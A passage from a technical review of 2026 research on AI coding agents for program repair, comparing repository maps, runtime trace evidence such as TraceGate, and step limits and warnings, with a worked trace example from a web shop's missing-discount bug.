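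SuperCoder's 8.5-point gain is statistically significant, but it may reflect the harness as much as the index. Without the index, the agent reached the correct file among its first five in only 44.3% of tasks. OpenCode, which relies on ordinary text search, did so in 75.3% with the same model. OpenCode solved 45.3% of the tasks, and SuperCoder's lead over it with the index on was not significant. Bhola and colleagues work for SuperAGI, which develops SuperCoder.

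Turning on the index also raised SuperCoder's rate of finding files by 40 points, to 84.5%, but raised its repair rate by only 8.5 points. In most of the additional cases, reaching the right file sooner evidently did not lead to a correct repair. Sepidband and colleagues also found a clear gain in finding files but almost none in repairs on SWE-Bench Pro. Their best map led to about four more solved tasks there than the baseline, and their worst to about twelve fewer.

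Maps can save many more tokens when agents answer questions about code. In *Codebase-Memory* (2026), an agent with a code graph achieved 90% of the answer quality of an agent that read files, using about a tenth of the tokens. The graph agent did worse on questions that required exact lines of code, which the graph does not store and repairs usually require.

A repository map can help only if agents use it. In *CodeCompass* (2026), agents did not use a graph tool in 51 of 88 trials, including all 30 trials on tasks involving structural dependencies. Average coverage was 99.5% in trials where they used the tool and 80.2% where they did not. But 31 of the 37 trials where they used it came from a single group of tasks, so these averages mostly compare different tasks.

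These trials included some server-side languages, and SWE-Bench Pro contains a few web applications, but the trials' main results do not separate web applications from other software. An ordinary call graph would miss the connection between the shop's page and its server unless it also linked each URL to the route that handles it.

### Showing agents what happened in a failed run

Unlike maps, which show how code could run, runtime evidence shows what it did. *DebugRepair* (2026) gives an example from a Java charting library that crashed on the input −0.5. The program correctly limited the value to 0.0 and stored it in `v`, but then calculated a colour, `g`, from the original input. The error message reported only an invalid argument, but printing the variables showed that `v` was 0.0 and `g` was −127, which pointed to the faulty calculation.

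Too much output can hide such a clue. *PracRepair* (2026) notes that full traces may contain many irrelevant calls and values, and a model still has to work out which ones explain the failure. According to *Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair via Code Property Graphs and Temporal Execution Graphs* (2026), repair systems often paste traces into the prompt as one long text, but shortening them can remove the part needed for diagnosis. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) describes a system that keeps only the last 2,000 bytes of an oversized trace. That works if the important event comes just before the failure. In the shop, the service drops the discount before the page calculates the total, so verbose output from the page could push the evidence out of the saved portion.

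TraceGate tries to choose the right amount. After a program fails, it records the error, the place where the program stopped and the values of variables there. For each new repair attempt, it then takes these steps:

1. It summarises the type of failure, the earlier attempts, the model and the remaining budget.
2. One learned rule decides whether to increase the budget, and another decides which evidence to show. The choices range from nothing extra to the full record, and can include running a diagnostic helper.
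3. If the failure and the evidence are essentially the same as before, it skips the attempt.
4. Otherwise, the repair model writes a patch, and TraceGate runs the tests.
5. It updates both rules, rewarding success and progress and penalising wasted tokens, delays and repetition.

Schuler, Mate and colleagues added *TraceGate* to five repair systems and ran them with three sizes of the model Qwen3.5. Each system first had two attempts at every task. TraceGate then solved an average of 20.5% of the tasks that remained unsolved.

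TraceGate also gave the systems more attempts, so this figure does not show that better evidence caused the improvement. In repeated runs, one unmodified setup solved 81.8% of tasks, and 5.7% went from unsolved to solved between runs. If that 5.7% is a share of all tasks, rerunning the setup unchanged would solve nearly a third of the 18.2% that were unsolved, at least as many as TraceGate did.

It is more useful to compare TraceGate with a fixed package of evidence that always shows the full record. The fixed package solved 163 of 203 tasks and used 22.3% more tokens than TraceGate, which solved 169 on average. With two other models, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, the two approaches recovered nearly the same share of tasks, but the fixed package again used 15–19% more tokens. Selecting evidence clearly saved tokens, but it is much less certain that the extra output made repairs worse. Better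 support for that idea comes from *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025), which Schuler and colleagues cite. It compared several ways of presenting traces and found that richer ones were not uniformly better.

*ReLog* (2026) separates the effect of runtime evidence from that of extra attempts more cleanly. Its system adds logging statements to a program, runs it and revises the statements. A version with the same number of revision rounds but no access to the real logs had a lower debugging score than the full system's 0.520, so the extra rounds alone do not explain the full system's score.

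TraceGate's tests used small Python programs, and most of these studies involve bugs that crash a program or fail a test in one process. The shop's missing discount causes no crash, and the evidence for it is split between a browser and a server.

### One request traced through the shop

A useful trace for order 1042 would follow the relevant values across each boundary. The page could attach an identifier to its request, and the server could include that identifier in its logs:

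```text
7f3a  database   subtotal: 120, discount: 20, couponCode: "SAVE20"
7f3a  service    subtotal: 120, couponCode: "SAVE20"
7f3a  response   200, subtotal: 120, couponCode: "SAVE20"
7f3a  page       discount: undefined, total: 120
```

The discount is present in the data the database returns but missing from the service's output, so the fault is in the service. The agent doesn't need to read the checkout code or the currency formatter, and it has no reason to change the stored data.

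The same four lines can expose a bad repair. If the agent names the field `discountAmount`, the new name appears in the service and response lines while the page still shows `discount: undefined`. If it puts the coupon rule in the page, the total becomes 100 but the response still has no discount.

The trace also gives an agent a natural place to stop searching, and it keeps the page's field name next to the evidence for the fault. It could therefore help with all three failures, though the developer would need to add a few logging statements and keep private data out of the logs. It would help less if it recorded only the subtotal or included every call inside Express and Mongoose.

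None of these studies has tested exactly this remedy on existing web applications. The closest evidence comes from FullStack-Agent, whose score on server tests with the database check fell sharply without its tool for sending requests. SlicePatch traces requests too, but only on the server.

### Step limits, warnings and reminders

A step limit stops an exploration loop, but it can also stop an agent that is making progress. Shepard and Albrecht tested four limits with and without their guides:

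| Guide | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% solved | 27.6% | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| Initial guide | 21.8% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Refined guide | 24.2% | 23.4% | 30.8% | 33.0% |

Without a guide, the agent used 2.3 times as many tokens with 200 steps as with 25 and solved about the same number of tasks, so a low limit would have saved money. With the refined guide, a limit of 50 steps would have lowered the score by almost ten points, apparently because the agent used its steps to reproduce and trace the bug and had too few left for the repair. The figures for 200 steps are averages of four trials, but the others come from single trials. Without a guide, results at 200 steps varied by five points between trials, so small differences in the table mean little.

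Forcing an agent to answer may help more than warning it about repetition. Tamoyan and colleagues tested SHERLOC on 100 Python tasks, removing one part at a time. Its F1 score for finding files fell from 63.2 to 61.8 without loop warnings, a drop that could easily be chance, and to 58.2 without the instruction to answer on the final turn. The test measured only locations, so it does not show whether forcing a coding agent to stop searching would improve its patches.

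A guide for Codex users, *RepoMirage and the Repository Context Reasoning Gap*, suggests a warning after more than 15 file reads without an edit, but reports no test of it. Such a warning would appear in many runs that are going well, since long searches were also common in the successful runs that Shu and colleagues studied. Prompting the agent to summarise its findings would do less harm than a hard stop. Wink's more selective warnings slightly reduced token use at Meta.

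Reminders have also shown little benefit against context loss. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no measurable difference when a small Gemma 4 coding agent was reminded of its last finding. Restating earlier changes likewise had a weak effect in Ma and colleagues' experiment. However, the Gemma 4 reminder covered only the last finding, which may not be what the agent had lost.

*TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the cost of runs, while the size of tool outputs explained 4%. A remedy that removed unnecessary turns would therefore cut costs substantially, but *TurnCost* leaves open whether agents can skip those turns without solving fewer tasks.
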